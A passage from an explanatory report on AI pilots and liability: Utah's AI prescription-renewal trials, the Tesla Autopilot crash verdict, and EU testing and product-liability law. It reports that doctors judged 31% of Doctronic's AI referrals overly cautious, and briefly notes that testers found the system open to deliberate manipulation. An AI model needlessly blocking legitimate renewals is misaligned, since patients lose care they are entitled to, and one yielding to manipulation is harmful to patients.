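| Stage two: doctors review every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to 500 patients, with reviews at least weekly |
| Stage three: doctors review a sample | 5–10% of renewals each month | 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every escalation or side effect |
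| Condition for moving on | Safety that satisfies the state; the agreement lists measures but no pass marks | 95% agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events, and the state's written approval |

The first stage of Nolla's trial lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight, according to the company's announcement, as quoted in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). The second stage would add about 500 patients, bringing the total to 600, according to KSL's article.

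### What each stage can detect

In stage one, a doctor can catch an unsuitable drug before the patient takes it. But Doctronic's doctors judge a renewal on the information the AI has gathered, so if the AI never asks about a new symptom, the case may look fine to them too. This stage also can't show how patients would fare with the AI alone, because a record of no injuries could be partly due to doctors blocking harmful prescriptions.

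Stage two removes that protection, so a Nolla patient might use an unsuitable cream for several days before a doctor sees the case. But the pilot can then show what happens when nobody intervenes first. Harms that develop slowly may still appear too late for the pilot to detect, since Nolla could finish both stages in 12 weeks.

By stage three, most prescriptions get no review. If Nolla issues 1,000 a month and one in 1,000 contains a serious error, about one patient a month receives a bad prescription. The monthly sample of 100 has only a 10% chance of including it, so the sample alone would take about ten months on average to find the first one. The review of side effects could find it much sooner if the patient notices a problem and reports it.

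Neither design includes a comparison group, so if a patient with heart disease goes to hospital after an AI renews their prescription, it may be impossible to tell whether a human doctor would have prevented the hospital visit.

### What a clean record proves

If the AI makes a serious error with probability p in each case, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p for which that chance is 5%. The bound is about 3% for 100 cases and about 0.6% for 500. Dividing three by the number of cases gives nearly the same answer.

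| Cases with no serious error | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Chance of missing an error that occurs once in 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 90% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 78% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 61% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 29% |

The true rate may be far below the bound. But if it were 0.6% and Nolla went on to treat 100,000 people, about 600 of them would receive a seriously wrong prescription.

The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every serious error, that the error rate stays the same, and that the cases are independent. The rate could rise if later patients are older or sicker than the first ones, or if the company changes the AI. The cases would not be independent if, for example, one software fault affected every patient with a certain skin type. Reviewers could not detect that fault in 100 cases that included no such patient.

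Doctronic's long list of drugs makes its early record harder to interpret, because its first 250 patients amount to little more than one per drug. If a single drug accounts for 1% of renewals and the AI wrongly renews it half the time, the overall error rate from that drug is only 0.5%. There is then about a 29% chance that doctors would see no such error in the first 250 cases.

Nolla's targets have similar limits. An AI whose prescriptions doctors would reject 10% of the time has about a 6% chance of reaching 95% agreement over 100 cases. One that seriously harmed 1% of patients would have a 37% chance of causing no serious adverse events in 100 patients, even if the doctors prevented none of the harm. Fadul says that Nolla tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch. If none had serious errors, the upper bound on the serious error rate would be 0.03%, but he gives no error rate, and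 recorded cases may be easier than live patients.

The narrow choice of treatments probably protects Nolla's patients more than these numbers do, because a possible error rate of 3% is easier to accept for acne creams than for blood thinners.

### Who pays for an injury

Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's outputs. It also required Nolla to submit those terms to the state before the launch. This restriction on limiting liability resembles the federal ban on waivers in consent forms for unapproved drugs. The restriction covers only Nolla's agreements with its users, so if Nolla relies on another developer's model, that developer can still cap what it owes Nolla.

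Doctronic's agreement preserves the legal remedies of injured patients and third parties but has no such ban. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, has since listed changes to Doctronic's terms "to clarify liability".

The doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for mistakes. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not settled whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility, mostly because nobody has asked them to rule on it. Utah has agreed not to take licensing action against doctors who are only the named prescriber for Doctronic's renewals and have no contact with the patient, but this does not stop a patient from suing them.

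Doctronic must have the financial resources to run its service responsibly, but the agreement does not require insurance. The company says it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for its AI. Utah could have required such a policy for the pilot, since patients who sue a start-up may recover little if it cannot pay. Doctronic must also cover claims against the two state agencies, so Utah bears little of the financial risk of the experiment it authorised.

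### What patients and the state learn

Before a renewal request goes further, Doctronic must tell the patient that they are dealing with generative AI, how it will use and share their data, and how to complain to the state. The patient has to acknowledge this. Under the proposal, patients will also receive notice of the pilot, consent to take part and be able to ask for a human doctor at any point.

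The required disclosures do not include the AI's error rate, the questions the pilot has yet to answer, or whether a doctor will check the renewal before it goes out. The doctor's role changes between stages, and a patient who joined in stage one might reasonably assume that a doctor still approves each renewal in stage three. ABC News reports that Nolla obtains informed consent before the face scan.

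Doctronic reports to the state every month on how many requests the AI approved and refused, how often doctors agreed, and what complaints it received. It must also report any adverse health outcome it learns of from a renewal. The agreement sets no deadline for reporting these outcomes, whereas the sponsor of an unapproved drug must report serious unexpected reactions quickly. A final report, due 30 days after the pilot ends, must cover injuries and lawsuits. Nolla also reports monthly, including on patient numbers and outcomes.

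Either Doctronic or the AI office can end their agreement at any time, for any reason. If Doctronic breaks its obligations and cannot produce an adequate plan to fix the problem, the agreement lapses. But no particular injury or error rate stops the pilot automatically. Nolla's targets are clearer, but they determine when it may advance rather than when it must stop.

### Doctronic's first results

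After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Outside testers had found that the system might be vulnerable to deliberate manipulation. The office considered harm to ordinary users unlikely but did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

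Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations and wanted more information on the rest, which a second doctor then reviewed. At least one doctor found renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases where the AI recommended it. The AI referred the other 28% of cases to a doctor, and doctors considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious.

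Out of 1,000 requests, the AI would therefore recommend 720 renewals. The first doctor would agree with about 655 of them, and neither doctor would find renewal appropriate for about 22 on the information available. The method behind the 97% figure favors the AI, because a second doctor could overrule the first doctor's doubts but did not re-examine the renewals the first had approved. The doctors also worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review.

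These results describe only the version of the AI used during those five months. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after seeing how cautious it was. That might help patients who were sent to a doctor unnecessarily, but the AI could also approve some renewals that the more cautious version had rightly sent to a doctor. Doctors would need to check a fresh set of cases after that change, but the agreement does not require the patient count to start again.

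### Objections from doctors

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter urging the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. They had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. They argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment, and that patients who go without one may stay on an outdated or inferior treatment for months or years.

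The next day, the state rejected the demand for immediate suspension in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). It replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. These were good reasons to refuse, but they do not settle whether the later stages would be safe. The state has since formed a working group with the board, and board members took part in developing Nolla's pilot.

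The American College of Physicians (2026) objected to those later stages in June. It argued that agreement rates alone do not establish safety, because they may not show whether an AI misses important problems or performs worse for some groups of patients. It also warned that automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too readily, could raise the agreement rate without improving the AI. The college wants independent evidence before any renewals go out without a doctor's approval.

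The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) similarly objected that humans review cases only occasionally after the early ones. The state partly answers this in its slides, where it reports that doctors agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. An AI can match that rate of agreement and still make dangerous mistakes that doctors rarely make, so the independent review should examine the kinds of errors as well as their number.

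Another dispute concerns what information the AI has about the patient. In its May *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether the pilot should require access to existing health records. It compared Doctronic's information with what doctors across the country routinely have when they renew prescriptions, which is a fair standard if many of them also work without complete records. The state's slides list changes to the pilot, including improved requirements for health records and the removal of one drug from its list.

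Doctronic was still in stage one in August, seven months after the launch, so patients had not yet received renewals that no doctor had approved. The agreement does not require the independent review to finish before such renewals begin.

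## Driver-assistance software sold as a beta: the Tesla Autopilot verdict

Patients in Utah's pilots must at least acknowledge that an AI is handling their prescription, but nobody asks pedestrians whether they accept the software in passing cars. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami divided responsibility for a death and a serious injury between Tesla and a driver using its software. The driver had accepted Tesla's on-screen conditions, but the two victims had not agreed to any.

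### The crash on Card Sound Road

George McGee bought a Model S in early 2019. Its Autopilot combined cruise control that adjusts to traffic with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. On the industry's scale this was a Level 2 system, so the driver had to watch the road and stay in control at all times, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025).

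On 25 April 2019, McGee was driving on Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. The cruise control was limited to 45 mph there, but he pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph while the car kept steering. The dashboard displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake while he did this. About a minute later, he was reaching for a phone he had dropped when the car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were stargazing (Condon and Fischer, 2025, *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash case*). Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was seriously injured.

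The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before the impact, with only a visual alert. At 62 mph, a car travels about 150 feet in that time. McGee acknowledged that he would have had a clear view for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds, if he had been watching. The two sides disputed whether his foot on the accelerator had disabled the automatic braking.

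McGee admitted at once that he had been looking down, and he accepted that driving safely was his job. But he testified that he thought of Autopilot as a copilot that would avoid crashes.

### The beta label and the warnings

Tesla labelled Autosteer a beta. Before using it for the first time, a driver had to park, enable it on the touchscreen and agree to pay close attention. Each time he turned it on after that, the car displayed a message telling him to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. In the electronic owner's manual, Tesla restricted Autosteer to highways and limited-access roads, ruled out places where pedestrians or cyclists might be present, and warned of serious injury or death. McGee had not read the manual. Card Sound Road was the kind of road it excluded, but the software let him use Autosteer there.

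In contracts for AI services, a beta label reduces what the developer owes its customer. The label gave Tesla no such protection against the victims, who argued that the company had not adequately warned that Autopilot was "still in Beta". Judge Beth Bloom let the warning claim go to trial, mainly on other grounds, but excluded an expert's opinion that supplying beta software was a design defect. The case therefore gives little support to the idea that selling unfinished software is wrongful in itself.

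Bloom considered the on-screen messages closer to instructions than warnings, because they did not mention injury or death. The manual's warnings seemed clear to her, but Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, said they were hard to reach through the touchscreen. Bloom left the jury to decide whether that was why McGee had not read them.

### What Tesla knew about misuse

Autopilot locked a driver out for the rest of the drive if he kept ignoring prompts to pay attention. McGee had 23 of these "strikeouts" in about three months, many less than ten minutes apart. He often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and turned Autopilot on again. On the day of the crash, he had already had one strikeout and was one chime away from a second. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not give him more training or significantly restrict his use.

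Tesla had also received a more general warning from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the board recommended that carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for and get better at detecting inattentive drivers. Tesla did not respond. The plaintiffs pointed out that General Motors was already using geofencing, a restriction based on location, to keep its system on suitable roads. Tesla says that the federal vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA, later rejected the recommendations.

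Meanwhile, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, was telling the public to expect much more from the software. Two days before the crash, he predicted that human intervention would make driving less safe by the following year at the latest, and said he would be shocked if he was wrong. There is no evidence that McGee heard this, but Bloom thought such statements made the danger of relying on Autopilot less obvious to an ordinary buyer.

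Alan Moore, another of the plaintiffs' experts, said Tesla should have disabled Autosteer for a week after three forced disengagements. Tesla adopted a similar suspension in a 2023 recall, and Cummings thought it would probably have kept McGee from using Autopilot on the day of the crash. Neither side disputed that McGee was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash in the last five seconds. But Tesla could easily have acted on its own records during the previous three months. AI developers can likewise act when their logs show customers repeatedly bypassing an agent's approval step.

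Musk has acknowledged that Tesla improves Autopilot with data from its customers. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla put off restrictions to keep collecting this data. Bloom ruled before the trial that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla had recklessly disregarded human life "for the sake of developing their product and maximizing profit".

### How the jury divided the fault

On 1 August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, and assigned no responsibility to the two victims. It set compensatory damages at $129 million and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, according to Reuters' *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025). Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was $42.6 million, so it owed a total of about $243 million.

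McGee was not a defendant, so under the verdict no one has to pay his $86.4 million share of the damages. Under joint and several liability, the plaintiffs could have collected the full $129 million from Tesla.

Florida law has two tests for a defective design. A product fails the first if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. It fails the second if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. The plaintiffs said the car lacked geofencing, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The defect had to be a substantial cause of the injuries but did not have to be the main one, so Tesla could be liable even though the driver bore two-thirds of the fault.

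Punitive damages required clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. The jury instructions, quoted by the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), defined gross negligence as conduct so reckless that it showed a conscious disregard for the life, safety or rights of others. In setting the amount, jurors had to consider how much Tesla knew of the danger, how serious its misconduct was and how much money it had. They could not choose a sum that would destroy the company financially. They deliberated for about seven hours.

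The verdict suggests that a developer cannot rely on a warning alone if it foresees misuse, records it and has a feasible way to restrict it. The verdict does not establish a general duty to monitor customers. Florida law does not require a foolproof product, and one jury's decision does not bind other courts.

### Why McGee's acceptance did not bind the victims

Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that this was the first such case in which the victim was a third party. McGee's acceptance of Tesla's conditions was evidence of what he knew, and so of his share of the fault, but it could not waive other people's claims.

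Bloom noted that Florida courts regularly let bystanders sue over a poor warning to someone else. In one case, a woman sued a paint manufacturer for failing to warn the painters at her workplace that mixing its paint could give bystanders breathing problems.

The victims' rights still depended partly on what McGee had done. In Florida, a user's failure to read a warning normally defeats a claim that the warning was inadequate, even if someone else was injured. McGee had not opened his manual, and the Benavides family's claim about the warnings survived only because the manual may have been too hard to reach. Their claim that Tesla should have built in restrictions did not depend on whether he had read it. Restrictions in the product therefore protect third parties more reliably than warnings to its user.

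Two other claims failed before the trial. The plaintiffs could not sue over Tesla's statements about Autopilot because the victims had not relied on those statements. They also could not show a manufacturing defect because nothing suggested that McGee's software differed from Tesla's design. Bloom rejected their argument that mistakes in AI software might count as manufacturing defects.

### Tesla's defence

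Tesla (2025) argues in its post-trial motion that McGee alone caused the crash because he was speeding in the dark with his eyes off the road. It says that no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator, and that tests of the most advanced 2019 cars found none that could have avoided a crash at his speed.

That is a strong answer to the claim about automatic braking, but it is weaker on geofencing and driver monitoring, which could have turned Autopilot off long before McGee reached the junction. He would then have had to steer the car himself, which would have given him a good reason to leave the phone on the floor. But he might have reached for it anyway, as the plaintiffs' experts conceded, and drivers without Autopilot have run the same stop sign. The jury had to judge how McGee would have behaved with Autopilot off, which nobody can verify.

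Tesla also argues that any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting many others, so a company that has to pay for the harm those few cause may remove the feature, and more people could die. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) calls such liability an "innovation tax". It adds that the extra braking the plaintiffs wanted could make cars stop for hazards that aren't there and be hit from behind.

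Tesla published figures as evidence that accidents were far less frequent with Autopilot on, but the plaintiffs said these misrepresented the true rates. A fair comparison would cover the same kinds of road, because there are fewer crashes per mile on highways, where Tesla meant drivers to use Autosteer. If Autopilot does save lives on highways, restricting it to them by geofencing would have preserved most of that benefit. The argument about innovation is therefore a stronger objection to the size of the punitive award than to liability for the missing restrictions.

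### The appeal

In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal (2026)). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Alabama and Georgia. Those states' attorneys general filed a brief supporting Tesla on 9 July, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The appeal was still pending in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

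Tesla asks for judgment in its favour or a new trial, and otherwise for smaller damages.

| Possible result | Compensatory damages from Tesla | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judgment stands | $42.6 million | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Punitive damages capped at three times Tesla's compensatory share | $42.6 million | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| Punitive damages no higher than that share | $42.6 million | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |
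| No punitive damages | $42.6 million | None | $42.6 million |
| No punitive damages, and total compensatory damages cut to $69 million | About $23 million | None | About $23 million |

Florida limits punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, so the cap depends on whether the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensatory damages or the full $129 million. Three times Tesla's share is $127.7 million, well below the $200 million punitive award. Three times the full amount is $387 million, which would put the award within the limit.

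Tesla's best argument against any punitive damages relies on *Tesla v. Banner*, a February 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court refused to allow them after another Autopilot crash. That court found that the technology was state of the art and met industry standards. Bloom distinguished the case because the plaintiffs before her had evidence of what Tesla knew and of restrictions that other carmakers had built. The Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group, stresses in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the jury held the driver primarily responsible. This argument is weaker because punitive damages depend on how badly Tesla behaved, and a company with a third of the fault can still have behaved recklessly.

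### The missing crash data

Tesla repeatedly denied having key crash data, but a forensic expert hired by the plaintiffs recovered it, and Tesla said it had made an honest mistake, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash case*. Tesla later argued in its motion that the data was a distraction that inflamed the jury, and that the court had already rejected a claim that it withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith. Bloom then sanctioned the company in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, Electrek reports.

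Even if it was a mistake, the injured people could not get the record of their accident from the company that collected it. Such records can decide a case. Moore relied on video from the car to testify that the software had detected the obstacles, and without that video the jury might have heard little more than McGee's admission that he wasn't looking. A developer's duty to monitor would protect third parties better if it included preserving accident records and giving them to the injured people or an independent investigator.

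### Public roads as a social experiment

Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft University of Technology, regards the introduction of any technology with little operating experience as an experiment on society. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), he explains that individual informed consent does not work well for such experiments, because it may be impossible to identify everyone at risk and the information they would need may not exist yet. If everyone had to agree, any one person could also block a technology that would greatly benefit the rest. For example, a single pedestrian could block a driver-assistance system that prevents thousands of crashes.

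He proposes 16 conditions instead, derived from four principles of medical ethics and a fifth, responsibility.

| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 1. Other reasonable ways to learn about the risks and benefits have been exhausted<br>2. Someone monitors data and risks while addressing privacy<br>3. Those in charge are able and willing to adapt or stop the experiment<br>4. They contain risks as far as reasonably possible<br>5. They scale up deliberately, to avoid large-scale harm and learn more<br>6. The set-up is flexible and does not lock society into the technology<br>7. The experiment does not undermine resilience |
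| Doing good, and responsibility | 8. It is reasonable to expect social benefits<br>9. Responsibilities are clearly distributed |
| Respect for autonomy | 10. The subjects are informed<br>11. Democratically legitimised bodies approve the experiment<br>12. The subjects can influence it<br>13. The subjects can withdraw |
| Justice | 14. Vulnerable people are excluded, given extra protection or benefit particularly<br>15. Hazards and benefits are fairly distributed<br>16. Harm is reversible or, if it cannot be, compensated |

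Autopilot in 2019 met some of these conditions. It was reasonable to expect benefits, and Tesla monitored its drivers. But Tesla fell short on the third condition because it could have restricted McGee and did not, and allowing Autosteer on roads that its manual excluded is hard to reconcile with the fourth. The seventh condition concerns the capacity to cope with surprises. Autopilot relies on an attentive driver for this, and NHTSA later concluded that Tesla's controls did not sufficiently ensure attention.

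The conditions on autonomy are met least well for bystanders. Nobody told Benavides and Angulo that a car on that road might be running beta software, and a pedestrian can withdraw only by staying away from roads. The eleventh condition therefore matters more, because a legislature or regulator can decide for everyone where unfinished driving software may operate and what limits it must have. NHTSA investigated Autopilot and Tesla recalled cars, but the recall came in December 2023, more than four years after the crash.

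Van de Poel calls the list a first attempt. Its terms are open to dispute, since Tesla could argue that it had contained the risk as far as was reasonable in 2019. The last condition is easier to apply to this crash. A death cannot be reversed, so only compensation remains. The jury awarded it more than six years after the crash, and the amount still depends on the appeal.

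## European Union law on testing, disclosure and compensation

The Tesla verdict rested on Florida law. In the European Union, the AI Act sets conditions for trying some AI systems on people before they go on sale. A code of practice under the Act describes what developers of the most powerful models should test and report. The new Product Liability Directive determines who compensates people injured by a defective product.

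### Testing high-risk systems on people

The AI Act's strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps decide who gets public benefits. A company may test such a system in real conditions before selling it. The Act's *Recital 141* explains that this testing is meant to speed up development, but that it needs safeguards, including informed consent, because of its possible consequences for individuals.

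Article 60 of the EU AI Act requires the company to send a testing plan to the national authority that supervises products on the market. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the company may treat the plan as approved, unless national law prohibits tacit approval. The FDA's 30-day rule for expanded access works in much the same way. An understaffed authority could therefore let a test begin without examining the plan.

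A test may last up to six months. The company can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why. The plan must describe the population involved, but the Act sets no minimum or maximum number of participants. As with the Utah pilots, 100 cases without a serious error are still compatible with an error rate of 3%, so a small test could reach its time limit with too few cases to estimate the error rate precisely.

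Before a deployer decides to take part in a test, it must be told everything about the test that is relevant to that decision. It must also agree with the developer on who is responsible for what. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's beta terms guarantee this. The developer must also register the test in an EU database, but only the authorities can see the entry unless the developer agrees to make it public.

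#### Consent and withdrawal

Article 61 of the EU AI Act requires a person's freely given consent before they take part in a test. The company must explain the test's purpose, conditions and expected duration, how to have the AI's decisions reversed or disregarded, and whom to contact. Participants can refuse, or leave at any time, without giving a reason or suffering any disadvantage. They receive a dated copy of their consent and can have their personal data deleted if they withdraw.

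The list in Article 61 includes "possible inconvenience" but not the risk of injury, the faults the company already knows about, or who would pay for treatment. The FDA's model form for unapproved drugs covers all three more fully. A company could comply with the wording of Article 61 and still leave a participant poorly informed, although a court might hold that consent is not informed if the participant was not told of the known risks.

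In law enforcement, a company can test a system without people's consent if asking for it would make the test impossible. The test must then have no negative effect on them, and the company must delete their data afterwards.

#### Reversible decisions and reports of harm

Article 60 allows a test only if people can effectively reverse and disregard the AI's predictions, recommendations and decisions. An employer can reconsider an applicant whom the software rejected, and a doctor can ignore a suggested dose, but nobody can take back a drug that the patient has swallowed. The condition therefore favours systems that advise a person over systems that act on their own.

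The company must report serious incidents to the authority and deal with the cause immediately. If it cannot, it must suspend or end the test. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of fundamental rights obligations (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). The usual deadline is 15 days after the company becomes aware of the incident, or ten days for a death. The company can send an incomplete report first and the rest later (Taylor Wessing, 2025). Utah's agreement with Doctronic sets no such reporting deadline. Under the Act, authorities can inspect a test without warning.

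The company is liable for damage during the test, but only under whatever liability law already applies. Article 60 creates no compensation fund and requires no insurance. EU law on drug trials is more protective, because every member state must have a system, such as compulsory insurance, for compensating injured participants.

### What changed in 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, widened the testing rules in July. The rules had covered only a list of sensitive uses, such as employment and education. They now also cover high-risk AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The testing rules in those laws continue to apply.

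The EU AI Act's new *Article 60a* lets member states allow tests of AI in another group of products, including cars and aircraft. It carries over the rules on consent, withdrawal, duration, incidents and liability, but omits the condition that decisions must be reversible. This removes a protection where harm may be permanent, although the condition would be impractical there because nobody can reverse a decision to brake too late. The consent rule doesn't replace that protection, because the Act defines a test subject as someone who participates, which covers a driver testing a car but presumably not a pedestrian the car hits.

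The testing rules have applied since 2 August 2026, but the requirements that the tests are meant to check do not apply yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives their new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, a company can sell a high-risk system without meeting those requirements. Systems already on sale when the requirements begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. For the next year or more, a company may therefore face fewer obligations under the Act if it sells a system than if it tests one on volunteers.

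### The code of practice for general-purpose AI

Most previews are general-purpose models, which the Act regulates separately. A model is placed on the market when its developer first makes it available in the course of business, whether paid or free. The European Commission's examples, as listed by the law firm Freshfields, include access through a programming interface and through a chatbot on a website. A model offered to paying customers has therefore been placed on the market, even if the developer calls it a preview.

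Developers of models that pose "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, must assess and reduce that risk. The European Commission describes this as an obligation to evaluate models before they reach the EU market. A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet it, and developers that have not signed the code must show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed.

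#### Before release

The code requires developers that sign it to assess at least four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, loss of human control over the model, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each developer defines in advance what level of risk it will accept, and may release the model only if it finds the remaining risk acceptable. The code suggests staged access as one safeguard, with the developer widening access depending on what monitoring finds.

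By the time of release, the developer must give the Commission's AI Office a report that describes the model, its tests and safeguards, and the reasons for releasing it. Qualified outside evaluators should also test the model. A developer can skip outside testing if the model is as safe as one already assessed, or if the developer searched early and found nobody suitable. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty. Under the code, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, which is longer than many outside evaluators have had.

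The developer still decides whether its own model is safe enough to release and does not need the AI Office's approval. It sends its report to the AI Office but publishes a summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. A hospital that wants to know which tests are unfinished may therefore not get that information, even though the AI Office already has the report.

#### When the report may be late

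A signatory may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and the developer promptly provides an interim report with its reasons for releasing the model and any important changes in the risks.

The extension gives the developer more time to write the report, but not to finish the assessment behind its decision. A drug's confirmatory trial, by contrast, supplies evidence that was missing at approval, and Makena's ended 64 months late. The code's extension is only about three weeks, but Claude Opus 4.6 came 73 days after Opus 4.5, so three weeks can be more than a quarter of a model's time as the newest version.

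Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro without a report, a few months before the code existed. Under the code, the AI Office would have received the reasons for the launch without delay and the rest of the report within 15 business days, but customers might still have had to wait for a report.

#### After release

Developers must keep collecting evidence about their models from sources such as user feedback, incident reports and outside researchers. Signatories generally have to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, about as often as drug companies with accelerated approvals report to the FDA.

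act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the Act's separate duty to track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay". The code turns this into deadlines for a first report:

| Incident | Deadline after the developer becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach involving the model | 5 days |
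| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

A report is not an admission of wrongdoing, so developers have one less reason to stay silent. But a developer can report only what it knows about, and deployers often see injuries first. The confidentiality clauses in some preview contracts could delay that information.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but the injured person receives none of that money.

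### The Product Liability Directive

The new directive imposes strict liability for defective products. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which was written before most products contained software.

Member states have until the same day to adopt the Directive into national law. If a state is late, claimants there generally cannot rely on the Directive directly against a private company. They would have to use the old national law, which courts must interpret in line with the Directive as far as they can.

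The Directive counts software as a product, including software that runs on the developer's computers and that customers use over the internet. OpenAI argued in the *Raine* litigation that ChatGPT is a service and so falls outside product liability law. That argument would be much harder to make in Europe.

#### Defects and updates

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how the company presented the product, how people could foreseeably use it, and whether it can learn new behaviour after the sale. They also consider warnings, but a warning alone cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

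A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It loses this defence if the defect came from an update it controlled, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. A developer that changes a hosted model every few weeks therefore remains liable for defects those changes introduce. The rule on missing updates comes close to a legal duty to monitor, because a developer has to look for faults to know which updates are needed. However, a product is not defective merely because a better version came out later.

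#### Access to evidence

The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But once the claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Such a rule is valuable in cases like Tesla's, where the company repeatedly denied having key crash data.

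The court can also presume the defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The company may rebut the presumption. This rule may matter more than any other in the Directive for an AI model whose developer cannot fully explain its behaviour.

#### Risks that nobody could discover

A company is not liable for a defect that no one could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under the company's control. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, so a company cannot use its own ignorance as a defence.

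This defence is poorly suited to early access. If a standard test would have revealed the fault and the developer had not finished running it, the fault was discoverable. The defence is more likely to succeed when no adequate test existed, as OpenAI said of long-range autonomy in February 2026. Even then, the developer would have to show that nobody could have found the particular defect, and developers keep control of hosted models long after launch. Member states may also remove the defence under certain conditions. Finland and Luxembourg did so under the old directive.

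#### Excluded losses and claimants

Only natural persons can claim, though they need not have bought or used the product. The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of data not used professionally. It excludes purely financial loss and damage to the defective product itself or to property used only for work. People cannot claim for discrimination or a breach of privacy alone.

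Nobody in the PocketOS case would have had a claim under EU product liability law, because PocketOS is a company, its data was used for professional purposes, and a renter left without a car has suffered inconvenience or expense rather than injury. National negligence and contract law may cover such losses, but in 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made fault-based claims over AI easier to prove.

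It is also unclear whether people injured in an Article 60 test can claim compensation under the Directive. A company is not liable under the Directive for a product it has neither placed on the market nor put into service, and the AI Act provides that an authorised test counts as neither. But the Act's definition applies only to the Act. The Directive has its own, broader definition, based on use in the course of business, so a court could still hold the company liable.

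### A preview model in a kitchen oven

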